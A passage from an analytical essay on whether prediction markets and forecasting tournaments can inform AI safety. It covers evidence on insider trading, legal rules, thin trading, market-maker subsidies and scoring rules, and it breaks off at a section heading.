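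Insiders aren't needed to explain these losses. Bürgi and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a model in which traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small probabilities. Contracts costing 10 cents or less lost over 60% on average. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) found that Polymarket purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, though the margin of error includes zero. With related contracts grouped and each group counted equally, these purchases made a small profit.

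Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, come closest to measuring how much other traders lose to informed ones. They compared "single-name" and "broad-based" markets using 41.6 million Kalshi trades up to March 2026. Single-name markets depend on one company or person, such as whether an executive will leave, so a few people may already know the answer. Broad-based markets depend on outcomes such as inflation or share indices, which nobody knows in advance. Orders moved prices more in single-name markets, and almost none of the movement reversed, which suggests that more of the traders there were informed.

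Makers nevertheless did better in single-name markets, earning an average of 1.91 cents a contract against 0.82 cents in broad-based ones. This was because takers were too optimistic. In single-name markets, contracts priced in the forties paid out only 37% of the time. The table shows who won and lost in these markets, before fees and assuming everyone held their contracts to the end.

| Single-name markets on Kalshi | The event did not happen | The event happened |
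|---|---|---|
| Takers who bet that it would | Lost $18.22 million | Won $8.31 million |
| Takers who bet that it wouldn't | Won $11.97 million | Lost $6.65 million |
| Makers | Won $6.25 million | Lost $1.66 million |

Takers who bet wrongly lost about $24.9 million. Takers who bet correctly won about $20.3 million of that, and makers kept the remaining $4.6 million. The winning takers included lucky guessers as well as people with real information, so $20.3 million is not an estimate of insiders' profits.

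In a market on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl, for example, the informed traders' winnings ultimately came from takers who bet that he would, even though makers traded with both groups. His stepson had mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, and members of the fraternity bet that Bezos would not go. Takers who bet that he would go bought 518,000 contracts at an average of 19 cents and lost about $98,000. Makers kept $29,274 of this, and takers who bet against his attendance, including the fraternity members, won the remaining $69,000 or so.

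Makers don't always profit. In a market on whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" on an earnings call, an executive said "Warner Brothers", which did not count under the rules. Traders who noticed bet heavily against the contract, and makers lost $75,754 over the life of the market. These traders had only listened to a public call and read the rules carefully, but they had the same effect on makers as insiders would have had.

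On Polymarket, too, a few traders take most of the gains. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) analysed 588 million trades and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. Successful traders mostly posted offers, while unsuccessful ones mostly accepted them. Akey and colleagues also examined the most successful accounts in detail and concluded that insider trading was unlikely to explain those accounts' performance.

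### How common is informed trading?

Estimates of insider trading vary widely, largely because researchers count different things. Mitts and Ofir screened Polymarket trades from February 2024 to February 2026 and scored each wallet-market pair. A pair scored higher if the wallet's bets were large compared with other people's, large for that trader, profitable, placed shortly before the event and all on one side. They flagged 210,718 pairs, which won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million in unusual profits. The win rate was more than 60 standard deviations above what chance would produce in their test.

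Chance is a weak comparison, though, because skilled outsiders also beat it. The screen also favours winners because profit is one of its five signals. The data covered nearly 50,000 wallets, with an average of more than four flagged markets per wallet. That looks more like frequent traders than employees with one secret each.

Mitts and Ofir call $143 million a conservative lower bound, because the screen leaves out small positions and insiders who keep their bets modest. But the figure could also overstate insider profits because, as they acknowledge, they cannot rule out coincidence or see a trader's full portfolio.

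Gómez-Cram and colleagues tested Polymarket accounts separately for skill and for suspected inside knowledge, and found far fewer suspected insiders than skilled traders. They classed 3.14% of 1.72 million accounts, or about 54,000, as skilled winners, Digital Today reports. To test for skill, they repeatedly reversed the direction of an account's trades at random and checked whether the real trades did better. They also searched for accounts that appeared, bet heavily on a single event and stopped. This search produced 1,950 candidates for trading on non-public information, about 0.1% of all accounts, according to *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026). Nobody has reported how many of these accounts actually traded on such information.

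Informed trading is probably much more common on some subjects than others. ACDC looked at Polymarket bets of at least $2,500 at 35 cents or less, which should win at most 35% of the time if prices are right. These bets won 14% of the time overall but 52% of the time in military markets. As with product launches, a small group knows the date of a military operation in advance. No comparable figure exists for AI companies, so the Unusual Whales analysis remains the main evidence on them.

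### Do other traders leave?

None of these studies shows other traders leaving, or spreads widening, after insiders appear in a market. Bartlett and O'Hara compare different kinds of market rather than the same market before and after insiders appear. Using the freshest quotes, they found that the cost of trading immediately (half the spread) was 0.7 to 1.2 cents higher in single-name markets. Using all quotes, which could be up to an hour old, they found no clear difference. Meanwhile, single-name trading grew from 0.3 million contracts a month to more than 80 million in about two and a half years.

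The public data make a before-and-after study difficult. Kalshi publishes quoted prices but doesn't identify accounts, so researchers can measure its spreads but can't see whether particular people stop trading. Polymarket's public record identifies wallets, which lets researchers follow people, but it contains only completed trades, so they can't measure spreads directly. Neither record includes people who never opened an account because they expected to lose to insiders.

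Even so, the results count against a simple version of the adverse selection story. Glosten and Milgrom's model predicts that the spread must cover everything makers lose to informed traders. Bartlett and O'Hara replace this with a condition that includes overpayment by other traders. If *s* is what makers earn per contract from half the spread, *a* the informed share of trades, *b* the average overpayment by everyone else and *L* the loss on an informed trade, makers stay in the market if

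*s* + (1 − *a*)*b* ≥ *aL*.

At a price of 50 cents, a trader who knows the answer costs the market maker 50 cents a contract. Half the spread on Kalshi averages about 3 cents, which covers these losses only if at most 6% of trades come from such informed traders. If 20% do, everyone else must overpay by an average of 8.75 cents a contract to make up the difference. In single-name markets, enough people overpay that market makers still profit.

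Unlike the uninformed traders in the earlier example, these people don't leave when trading becomes too expensive. They may enjoy betting on celebrities and earnings calls, or not realise how much it costs them. A market on safety incidents may not attract many such bettors. Without them, market makers would again have to rely on the spread, and the original theory would apply. Kalshi's success with single-name markets is therefore weak evidence that safety markets could survive the same share of insiders.

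Makers can sometimes tell when informed traders have arrived. Bartlett and O'Hara divided trading in single-name markets at prices between 30 and 70 cents into blocks of $500. When the previous 20 blocks had been fairly balanced, makers earned an average of $41 on the next one. When nearly all the trading had been on one side, they lost an average of $12. This gives makers a reason to withdraw temporarily, but the study did not measure whether they did.

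### Are insiders good for the market?

The case for allowing insiders to trade is that they know things other people want to know. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, told Axios that the platform "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market", as quoted in Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Gómez-Cram and colleagues offer some support by attributing Polymarket's accuracy to a small informed minority. But their data include about 28 skilled winners for every suspected insider, so most of that accuracy could come from outsiders doing good research.

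The information may also arrive too late to be of much use. Mitts and Ofir report that one account placed its first bet on the February 2026 US strike on Iran 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market still put the chance of a strike by the end of the month at 17%. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) tested Polymarket's value as an early warning using 208 unscheduled geopolitical events. One day before the first report of each event, the price implied a chance above 50% in only 56% of cases. A few large accounts profited from knowing when events would happen, but following their trades did not improve short-term predictions beyond the price alone.

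This evidence concerns wars, not AI, and a price may already reflect much of what the large accounts know. Still, it suggests that an insider can make a lot of money while giving the public very little warning. That hardly matters for a product launch, but people would need to hear about a dangerous flaw in time to act, and an insider who plans to bet has a reason to keep quiet until the bet is in place.

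The main objections to letting insiders trade concern fairness, duty and manipulation. Insiders take money from traders who could not have had the same information. Mitts and Ofir describe this as a transfer from ordinary traders that undermines the appeal of markets where anyone can profit from good forecasting. Employees who trade on company secrets also break promises to their employer, and a developer that fears leaks may let fewer staff see safety results.

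Manipulation may be the most serious objection for AI safety, because someone who can influence an outcome can bet on it first. Castro (2026) reports in *Polymarket's Five-Minute Markets Open to Manipulation, Paper Finds* that researchers at Stanford and Singapore Management University studied 16,000 five-minute Polymarket contracts on the price of Bitcoin. They estimated that a small group made $8.2 million by briefly pushing Bitcoin's price in the final seconds. An AI company employee might be able to delay a launch or an incident report with much less effort. None of the known AI cases involved manipulation, but an employee who had bet that a developer would report no incidents this year would have a financial reason to hide one.

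### The current rules and what a ban would do

Under US law, the legality of trading on inside information depends mostly on whether the trader broke a duty. The CFTC's Rule 180.1 prohibits fraud in commodity contracts, and in February 2026 the agency issued an advisory confirming that it can apply the rule to prediction markets. Traders may use their own analysis, but not information taken in breach of a duty to its source. According to Bartlett and O'Hara, Polymarket's rules largely follow this approach on both its main platform and its US exchange. AIBM's *Prediction Markets Landscape Scan* (2026) notes that the US exchange must meet the same federal requirements as Kalshi, but that it is unclear how long Polymarket can legally run its main crypto platform alongside it.

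Kalshi's own rule is stricter because it bars anyone with access to non-public information about a contract's subject, even if they owe no one a duty. It therefore excludes some potential traders in AI safety markets whom the other approach would allow.

| Trader | Allowed if the test is breach of duty? | Allowed under Kalshi's rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Employee using the developer's secrets | No | No |
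| Evaluator using results covered by a confidentiality agreement | No | No |
| Friend whom the person concerned freely told | Probably | No |
| Researcher who found an unpublished flaw in a public model | Probably | Unclear |

A safety market most needs informed outsiders like the researcher in the last row. Bartlett and O'Hara note that US courts chose the duty test for shares partly because banning all trading with unequal information would discourage research. Under Kalshi's rule, a researcher might reasonably wonder whether an unpublished discovery counts as non-public information and decide not to trade.

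A written ban also doesn't keep informed traders out by itself. Kalshi's rulebook has included the ban since its early versions, so the informed trading that Bartlett and O'Hara measured happened despite it. Kalshi added a surveillance and enforcement programme in February 2026, and that month it banned a video editor for the YouTuber MrBeast and a former candidate for governor of California. Stricter enforcement at Kalshi may push insiders towards Polymarket's main platform, where Mitts and Ofir say they face fewer legal constraints. In mid-2026 Congress was considering several bills, some of which would ban any use of important non-public information and others only its use in breach of a duty.

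No study has measured how a ban affects the flow of AI safety information. On present evidence, the immediate loss would be small, because none of the known or suspected trades at AI companies revealed anything about safety. A ban that worked could bring in more information from outsiders, because research pays better when fewer other traders already know the answer. In the earlier example, an outsider's research earned 10 cents a contract when 20% of traders were insiders, and it would earn 20 cents if there were none.

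A ban on insider trading would remove more information from prices on questions that only insiders can answer, such as whether a developer has quietly found a dangerous capability. Without their trades, the price would mostly reflect guesswork. But a ban needn't stop employees from telling a regulator or the public what they know, including details that a price can't convey.

Bartlett and O'Hara suggest a narrower rule, borrowed from the law on company takeovers. People who get confidential information about a takeover bid from the companies involved may not trade on it, even if they owe nobody a duty. A similar rule for prediction markets would bar trading on information that came from the subject of the contract. In AI markets, it would exclude employees, evaluators with confidential access and anyone they tipped off, but researchers could still bet on flaws they found themselves.

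## Why do AI safety questions draw so little money, and can a subsidy help?

Fear of insiders probably isn't the main reason AI safety questions attract so few traders. Staff at AI companies have a big advantage in predicting which company will have the best model next month, but little advantage in predicting whether Congress will pass an AI safety law. Yet traders put far more money into the first question. Safety contracts have other problems: few people enjoy trading them or need them as insurance, and they pay late, on odd terms or not at all. A sponsor can offset some of these problems with a subsidy.

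### Where the money goes

Prediction markets as a whole attract plenty of money. *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026) reports that combined monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from $26 billion in May 2026 to $53 billion in July, mostly because of sports. From July 2024 to April 2026, sports made up 80% of trading on Kalshi and 39% on Polymarket, according to Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026). Politics made up 4% on Kalshi and 32% on Polymarket, and cryptocurrency made up 7% and 20%. Everything else made up about a tenth of trading on each platform. On Sunday 13 September 2026, American football alone made up 59% of prediction market volume, according to ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume* (2026).

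These totals count each contract at its maximum payout of $1 rather than the price the trader paid. Someone who spends $5 on 100 contracts at 5 cents adds $100 to the volume. The totals therefore exaggerate how much cash changes hands, especially on unlikely events.

The table shows trading on five AI questions. The first three are about safety or the arrival of a capability, and the last two are about products and company value.

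| Question | Platform | Volume | Traders | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the US enact an AI safety bill before 2027? | Polymarket | $96,465 | 597 | Mid-2026 |
| Will OpenAI announce artificial general intelligence before 2027? | Polymarket | $78,000 | 504 | Mid-2026 |
| Will a major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027? | Kalshi | $27,258 | Not published | February 2026 |
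| Will Anthropic have the best AI model at the end of June 2026? | Polymarket | $1.82 million | Not given | June 2026 |
| What will Anthropic's valuation be when it goes public? | Polymarket | $319,365 | Not given | November 2026 |

The figures for the safety bill come from Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, a page of Polymarket trading data. Those for the OpenAI announcement and the best model come from Struct's *openai announces it has achieved agi before 2027*. The other two come from the platforms' own pages, Kalshi's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* and Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*. At July's average rate, Kalshi and Polymarket together took about five seconds to handle as much trading as the safety bill question has ever had.

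Struct's *Ai Markets*, a snapshot from 27 April 2026, shows that 19 people had recently traded the safety bill question. Over the same period, 765 had traded the question of whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of April, and 1,044 had traded the same question about OpenAI. The snapshot also shows $563 million of trading under Polymarket's "AI" label, but that label covers contracts about which company will have the highest stock market value, so the total is a poor measure of interest in AI itself.

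The Kalshi figure is uncertain, because ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* shows only $5,000 of trading in the same contract a few months later, with $4 in the latest 24 hours. One source may count each contract as $1 while the other counts the cash paid. At about 18 cents each, 27,258 contracts would cost roughly $5,000.

Interest in a safety bill has barely grown either. An earlier version of the question, covering 2025, closed with $110,000 of trading from 499 people, according to Struct's *us enacts ai safety bill in 2025*. By contrast, The Information reported that one OpenAI model release attracted nearly $10 million of bets in a week.

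Even the AI questions that attract money may not be very useful. Asterisk found $25 million of trading on which company would have the top model on a given date. Many of these contracts last only a week, and Kalshi's rely on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. A policymaker would learn little from them about what the models can do.

### Why few people trade for fun or protection

Sports fans accept losses because they enjoy betting on matches, but a safety bill is less entertaining, and its outcome may not be known for a year. Hedgers could take the fans' place. *Building the truth machine*, an essay based on a study of political contracts, gives the example of a New York business owner who buys contracts that pay out if the city raises corporate taxes, but it concludes that political markets currently have almost no hedgers.

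A firm that depends on one developer's model could similarly insure against a law that forced the developer to withdraw it. But a contract that pays a fixed $1 is crude insurance against a loss that would depend on the details of the law. Investors worried about AI regulation can instead sell shares in the affected companies. Polymarket's safety bill question also had only $13,492 of liquidity, meaning money ready to trade, so a firm with $1 million at stake could not buy meaningful protection there. The small size keeps hedgers away, which is partly why the market stays small.

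The same difficulty affects professional market makers. *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket ‘too thin’ for institutional use* reports patchy trading and large price movements even in contracts on financial and economic events, while institutional market makers were deciding whether to join. *Building the truth machine* reports that the spread exceeds 20% of the midpoint in most political markets. The platforms also divide the few available traders by writing different contracts. Of 1,826 active election events, only 18% appeared on both Kalshi and Polymarket.

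### Late, disputed and worthless payouts

A distant deadline ties up a trader's money. Suppose a contract pays $1 if no AI disaster of a certain kind happens within four years. A trader thinks the chance of this is 97% and can buy the contract for 92 cents. The expected gain is 5 cents, or about 1.3% a year, which may be less than a savings account pays. If it is, the trader has no financial reason to correct the price, even if it is wrong. A platform can reduce this problem by paying interest on open positions.

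A distant deadline doesn't always deter traders, though. Radde (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, counted $3.1 billion of trading on the 2028 US elections by early November 2026, more than the $2.7 billion on the 2026 midterms. Traders can sell before the deadline if others want to buy, which is much easier in a presidential race than in a contract with $4 of trading a day.

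A contract can also be worded so that its outcome doesn't resolve the question people care about. In *Mantic Monday* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander lists predictions that important disagreements depend on, including whether AI will be misaligned. He notes that many such questions are distant, conditional on something else or hard to settle. Platforms prefer events that an outsider can check, so they offer contracts on substitutes.

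The three safety questions in the table show how much the substitutes can miss. The AGI contract depends on what OpenAI announces, so it could pay out because of a marketing decision, or fail to pay out if OpenAI built such a system and kept quiet. The safety bill contract accepts any one of several kinds of restriction, including one that stops AI systems from dealing with customers, so a narrow law on customer service chatbots might count. According to Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, the research pause contract covers four named developers and relies on The New York Times to verify the outcome. Traders must therefore predict what a newspaper will report as well as what a company will do.

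Small differences in wording have cost traders a lot of money in other markets. After US forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president in January 2026, Polymarket decided that the operation was not an "invasion", because its rules required an attempt to control territory. In another case that Alexander describes, a contract on a Ukrainian town relied on maps from the Institute for the Study of War. Hours before the deadline, the institute's map briefly and wrongly showed the town as captured, and Polymarket paid out based on it. The institute said the change was unapproved and dismissed a staff member. An AI contract that depends on a developer's own statements gives the developer's staff similar power over the payout.

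A correct bet on the worst outcomes may be worthless. Nobody could collect on a contract that pays if AI causes human extinction, so even a trader who thought the chance was 10% would have no financial reason to buy it. Disasters that some people survive create a milder version of the problem. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a disaster happens, the chance of the disaster is 10%, and winners could collect and use their money in only a fifth of those cases. The contract is then worth 2 cents, and someone who read that price as a probability would underestimate the danger by a factor of five. Sponsors can instead ask about warning signs or smaller incidents, where winners could still collect, but then they have to judge for themselves what those imply about a catastrophe.

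New laws may also rule out some questions. In November 2026, the US Senate passed a bill that would ban contracts on terrorism, assassination, war and an individual's death (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat*). The House has not passed it. If it became law, a contract on whether terrorists would use AI in an attack would probably be illegal.

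### Are thin markets less accurate?

Thin markets don't necessarily forecast badly. The 2024 US elections allow an unusually direct comparison because Kalshi listed contests of very different sizes, and FiveThirtyEight, a statistical model based largely on polls, forecast many of the same ones. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, scored both sets of forecasts every day using the squared-error penalty common in forecasting tournaments. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25.

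| Contest | Traded on Kalshi | Kalshi's error | FiveThirtyEight's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidency, national | $168 million | 0.185 | 0.252 |
| Senate, 19 races | $10.1 million | 0.090 | 0.094 |
| Control of the House | $424,000 | 0.264 | 0.233 |
| House, 24 districts | $236,000 | 0.241 | 0.192 |

Kalshi did better than the model where traders had put in millions of dollars and worse where they had put in thousands. Across the 24 House districts, it scored little better than a coin flip and beat the model in only four. A trader who had followed FiveThirtyEight's forecasts there would have made a profit of 58 cents on every dollar staked. But an average of less than $10,000 was traded per district, so few people had a strong reason to collect that profit.

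The House contracts were new and opened only six days before the election, so even a well-funded market might have needed more time. All 24 resolved on the same set of votes, and Crane and Strumpf warn that the sample is too small to separate the effect of thin trading from that of one bad week.

Other evidence is mixed. *Building the truth machine* cites earlier work by Wolfers and Zitzewitz, who found that markets with only 20 to 60 participants produced accurate forecasts. It also cites Clinton and Huang's analysis of more than 2,500 political contracts from 2024. In that analysis, PredictIt, which limited each trader to $850 per contract, predicted the right outcome 93% of the time, compared with 78% for Kalshi and 67% for Polymarket. Busier markets were no more accurate after controlling for the type of event.

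Crane and Strumpf found the opposite ranking in the national presidential race, where PredictIt's error was 0.219 and Polymarket's was 0.166. Clinton and Huang measured how often the price was on the right side, across platforms that listed different contracts. Crane and Strumpf compared prices on the same contest and the same days, which is fairer, but the national race is only one event.

How long a market runs may matter more than either study could show. Asterisk examined markets on Kalshi and Polymarket from January 2024 to March 2026. More trading went with more accuracy in markets that lasted at least 90 days, but there was no statistically significant relationship in shorter ones. Most AI safety questions run for months or years, so they fall in the longer group, where a lack of trading appears to reduce accuracy.

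Covid questions are the closest parallel to a safety warning, and their record is discouraging. In 2021 Kalshi ran regular questions on cases and vaccinations, which attracted an average of only $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant arrived, traders on one of them put the chance that German cases would exceed 35,000 at 3%, and cases later passed that level.

Thin markets are also cheap to manipulate. *Building the truth machine* estimates what it would cost to move the price of each political contract by 5 cents. By its standard, only 1.3% of the contracts cost enough to move that news organisations should report their prices. A developer that wanted a safety risk to look small could lower the price of a thin contract for little money.

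### How a sponsor can pay for trading

A sponsor who wants a forecast can run a market maker at a loss. The market maker is a computer program that sells contracts to anyone at any time, and a formula sets the price. The economist Robin Hanson designed a standard formula that limits the sponsor's loss, the logarithmic market scoring rule.

Let *q*₁ be the number of contracts sold that pay $1 if the event happens, and *q*₂ the number that pay $1 if it doesn't. The sponsor chooses *b*, a sum in dollars that controls how much trading it takes to move the price. The program keeps track of a cost function:

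*C* = *b* ln(e^(*q*₁/*b*) + e^(*q*₂/*b*))

Each buyer pays the amount by which the purchase increases *C*. For a very small purchase, this gives a price per contract of

*p* = e^(*q*₁/*b*) / (e^(*q*₁/*b*) + e^(*q*₂/*b*))

which always lies between 0 and 1, so people can read it as a probability. Buying raises the price smoothly, and selling lowers it again.

Suppose *b* is $1,000 and the sponsor wants to open the market at 5%. It can start *q*₁ at 0 and *q*₂ at 2,944, where the 2,944 shares are a bookkeeping entry and nobody owns them. Since e^2.944 is 19, the opening price is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%, and *C* is 1,000 × ln 20, or $2,996.

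A trader who thinks the true chance is 20% keeps buying until the price reaches that level, because each contract before then costs less than the 20 cents the trader thinks it is worth. This takes 1,558 contracts. Since e^1.558 is 4.75, the new price is 4.75/(4.75 + 19), or 20%, and *C* rises to 1,000 × ln 23.75, or $3,168. The trader pays the increase in *C*, which is $172, or about 11 cents a contract. If the event happens, the contracts pay $1,558 and the profit is $1,386. If it doesn't, the trader loses $172. If 20% is the right probability, the expected profit is 0.2 × $1,386 − 0.8 × $172, or about $140.

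If the event happens, the sponsor loses *b* times the logarithm of the final price divided by the opening price. The final price can't exceed 1, so the loss can't exceed 1,000 × ln(1/0.05), or $2,996. If the event doesn't happen, the sponsor can lose at most $51. The loss doesn't depend on the number of traders. If one trader moves the price from 5% to 12% and another moves it from 12% to 20%, together they make as much as a single trader who moved it from 5% to 20%.

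An expected profit of $140 might pay for an hour or two of an expert's time. To raise it to $5,000, enough for a serious investigation, the sponsor must increase *b* to about $35,800. The trader has to stake about $6,150, and the sponsor's worst-case loss rises to about $107,000. The sponsor must be able to pay that sum, though it shouldn't expect to. If 20% is the right probability and the price stops there, the sponsor loses $5,000 on average, which is the trader's expected profit.

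Opening at 50% would reduce the worst-case loss to about $24,800. But if everyone already believed the event was unlikely, the sponsor would be paying the first traders to move the price down to that shared estimate. Markets on unlikely events are expensive to subsidize because a low opening price has so far to rise if the event happens.

The subsidy also shifts the cost of adverse selection to the sponsor. Unlike the market makers in Glosten and Milgrom's model, Hanson's program doesn't widen its spread when insiders arrive, and the sponsor covers its losses to them, up to the limit. Informed people can therefore trade even when nobody else is trading for fun, and the no-trade theorem doesn't apply because the sponsor is willing to lose money.

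Money for subsidies clearly exists. *Building the truth machine* proposes that prediction market platforms use some of their sports income to pay market makers on important political questions, with philanthropic and government funders adding more. The essay treats accurate prices as a public good. That also makes sponsors hard to find, because anyone who waits for someone else to pay gets the forecast for free.

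### What sponsored markets have achieved

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) studies small markets that Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company ran for their own staff. About 1,500 people traded at Google and about 300 at Ford. Google's staff traded with one another in play money that they could exchange for tickets in a prize draw, while Ford used a market maker based on Hanson's rule. The markets' forecasts had an average squared error up to 25% lower than those of the companies' own experts.

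At Google, however, prices overstated the chances of outcomes that would be good for the company. The bias shrank as traders gained experience. An internal market at an AI developer might similarly overstate the chance that a new model would pass its safety tests, where optimism would be most dangerous.

Google also subsidised participation indirectly, by including many entertaining questions in its 2005 market to attract staff. Asterisk's contributor did the same when he built a replacement in 2020. On the public platforms, entertaining questions have so far not drawn more trading to useful ones. Monthly trading on the questions Asterisk considered useful was $466 million in early 2026, below its peak of $534 million around the 2024 election, even though sports betting had grown enormously.

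George Mason University ran SciCast, a public market for forecasting science and technology, with money from IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. More than 10,000 people registered. SciCast extended Hanson's rule so that traders could link questions, for example by estimating how likely one breakthrough would be if another happened first. On most questions, its prices were more accurate than a simple average of the participants' forecasts. SciCast closed in 2015 after its funding ended, so the subsidy had not created a market that could survive without it.

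Scientific replication markets are the best evidence that a small subsidy can reveal what experts know. Dreber and colleagues (2015), in *Using Prediction Markets to Estimate the Reproducibility of Scientific Research*, asked researchers to bet on whether 44 published psychology findings would hold up when other teams repeated the experiments. They ran two sets of markets with just under 50 active traders each, gave every trader $100 to bet with, and used Hanson's rule to set prices. The markets correctly predicted 71% of the 41 replications finished in time, compared with 58% for a survey of the participants before trading.

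The stakes were only about $200 a question. But the organisers had recruited people who already knew the field, and every question had a clear test and was settled within a reasonable time. The traders also weren't risking their own money, which removes most of the reason to fear a better-informed opponent. Some AI safety questions are of this kind, such as whether an outside team will be able to reproduce a published jailbreak. Questions about a developer's unreleased models are much harder to settle in public.

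Markets may also have only a small advantage over surveys. When Gordon and colleagues (2021) pooled four replication projects covering 103 findings, the markets correctly predicted about 73% of the outcomes, but survey answers were almost as closely related to the results.

### Does the subsidy buy new information?

Hanson's rule pays whoever moves the price in the right direction first, whether that person spent a month on research or read an announcement a second before everyone else. Suppose a developer publishes a test result that makes an event 20% likely instead of 5%. With *b* at $35,800, the first trader to react can expect to make $5,000 of the sponsor's money for being quick, although everyone would have known the same thing within minutes.

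An insider can also take money that the sponsor intended for researchers. An insider who knows the event will happen makes about $106,800 by moving the price from 5% to 99%, which leaves only about $360 for anyone else. If an outsider has already moved the price from 5% to 20%, the outsider makes about $49,600 and the insider about $57,200. The subsidy therefore rewards an outsider who trades before the insider, but someone deciding whether to begin a month of research can't know who will trade first.

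AI systems make this race faster and cheaper. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a 2026 post, Alexander reports that the founder of a forecasting company said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. It could bet on hundreds of markets a week, including ones too small to be worth a person's time. The founder did not expect to repeat this, because his AI had taken most of the easy profits and similar systems were now competing for the rest. Alexander thought the best AI and human forecasters were too close in skill to say which were better.

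AI forecasting systems could partly solve thin participation. One such system gave Alexander a forecast in five minutes, citing 212 sources, for $8. An expected profit of $140 is poor pay for an expert, but it would cover 17 forecasts at that price. A sponsor could therefore use small subsidies to get AI systems to trade on hundreds of neglected safety questions.

But a sponsor who wants only what AI can work out from public sources could buy the $8 forecast directly. *Building the truth machine* gives two reasons to keep the market. Prices show AI systems which questions are worth more work, and people know things that no AI can look up. The essay gives the example of an AI expert who notices a remarkable new ability in the model she is using. The second reason is stronger for AI safety, because a sponsor would want to pay for information such as a researcher's unpublished experiment.

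A sponsor can direct more of the money to such people by getting an AI forecast first and opening the market at that probability. Suppose the AI forecasts 18%. With *b* at $35,800, a trader who moves the price from 18% to 20% can expect to make about $47, instead of the $5,000 available if the market had opened at 5%. A researcher whose experiment showed that the true chance was 60% could still expect to make about $15,600. The sponsor's worst-case loss also falls, from about $107,000 to about $61,000.

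This only stops the subsidy from paying for information that was already public when the market opened. Later announcements would start a new race to trade on the news, so the sponsor could stop trading before scheduled ones and reopen at an updated AI forecast. It could also record what the AI would have forecast each day without seeing the market price, then score both the forecasts and the prices once the outcome was known. If the market did no better than the AI over many questions, the subsidy would have bought little that the sponsor couldn't have had for $8.

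## Who takes part in AI forecasting tournaments, and who stays away?

In a subsidised market, the first person to trade on a piece of information gets most of the subsidy for it. A forecasting tournament can avoid that race by paying each entrant for their own accuracy, so that a better-informed rival doesn't reduce anyone else's pay. If the tournament pays only the top-ranked entrants, such a rival does reduce what others can earn, and adverse selection becomes a problem again. Two large projects run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, show less sign of adverse selection than of the simpler problem of thin participation. Many experts dropped out of one, and few AI company staff joined the other.

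### What a scoring rule pays for knowledge

The squared penalty described earlier is the Brier score, and a lower score is better. If the true chance is *p* and a forecaster states *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

A forecaster cannot change the first term. The second is the penalty for being wrong, so correcting a forecast is worth the square of the correction, which is very little when the correction is small.

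Suppose the true chance of an event is 20% and most people think it is 5%. A forecaster who states 20% has an expected score of 0.16, against 0.1825 for one who states 5% (lower is better). If a full point is worth $1,000, the first forecaster earns $22.50 more on average, but the result of any single question varies widely. If the event happens, the first forecaster earns $262.50 more than the other. Four times out of five it doesn't happen, and the first forecaster earns $37.50 less.

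A sponsor who pays $1,000 minus the penalty would pay the better forecaster an average of $840 and the other $817.50, so nearly all the money pays for what everyone already thought. The sponsor would have to make each point worth about $222,000 to offer $5,000 for the correction, enough for a serious investigation. It would also owe the same reward to every entrant who reached 20%, even by copying, whereas a subsidised market pays for each price movement once.

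On the other hand, a fixed scoring rule doesn't count rivals' scores when it sets a forecaster's pay. An outsider loses nothing when an insider enters, so learning of it gives them no reason to leave. How many people take part therefore depends mostly on whether the pay covers their time.

### Why winner-take-all prizes reward exaggeration

Suppose 100 people compete for a single $10,000 prize by forecasting five unrelated events, and everyone correctly believes that each event has an 80% chance of happening. If they all forecast 80%, they tie and get $100 each. If one entrant instead forecasts 100% for every event, that person wins the whole prize when all five events happen, which has about a 33% chance. The exaggerator wins about $3,300 on average, despite having a worse expected score (0.20 per question instead of 0.16). If the only choices are to forecast 80% for every event or 100%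 for every event, exaggerating earns more on average than honesty until about a third of the entrants do it.

An insider who knew all five answers would also get a perfect score, and the honest entrants would win nothing. People who suspect that an insider has entered have good reason to stay out, or to exaggerate their forecasts and hope for a tie. As with bounties, their absence shouldn't set off further departures, because those who stay have fewer rivals.

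Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, acknowledge the distortion, citing work by Lichtendahl and Winkler on how large prizes for top performers encourage extreme forecasts. One remedy is to award the prize by lottery. Each entrant starts with an equal chance, which then rises or falls with the difference between their score and the average of everyone else's. With 100 entrants, the chance of winning is

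1% × (1 + others' average score − own score)

On a single question, exaggerating now lowers a forecaster's chance of winning from 1% to 0.96%, so it is better to forecast honestly. An insider who knows the answer has a 1.16% chance of winning, which lowers each of the others' expected winnings by about 16 cents. The computer scientist Jens Witkowski and colleagues extended the idea to many questions by holding a draw for each and giving the prize to whoever wins the most draws.

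The lottery protects outsiders from insiders by reducing the reward for knowledge. Someone who improves a forecast from 5% to 20% raises their chance in a single draw from 1% to about 1.02%, which adds $2.25 to their expected winnings from a $10,000 prize. Counting wins over many questions favours skilled forecasters more strongly, but it does little for a researcher with an important finding about only one question.

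### The 2022 tournament

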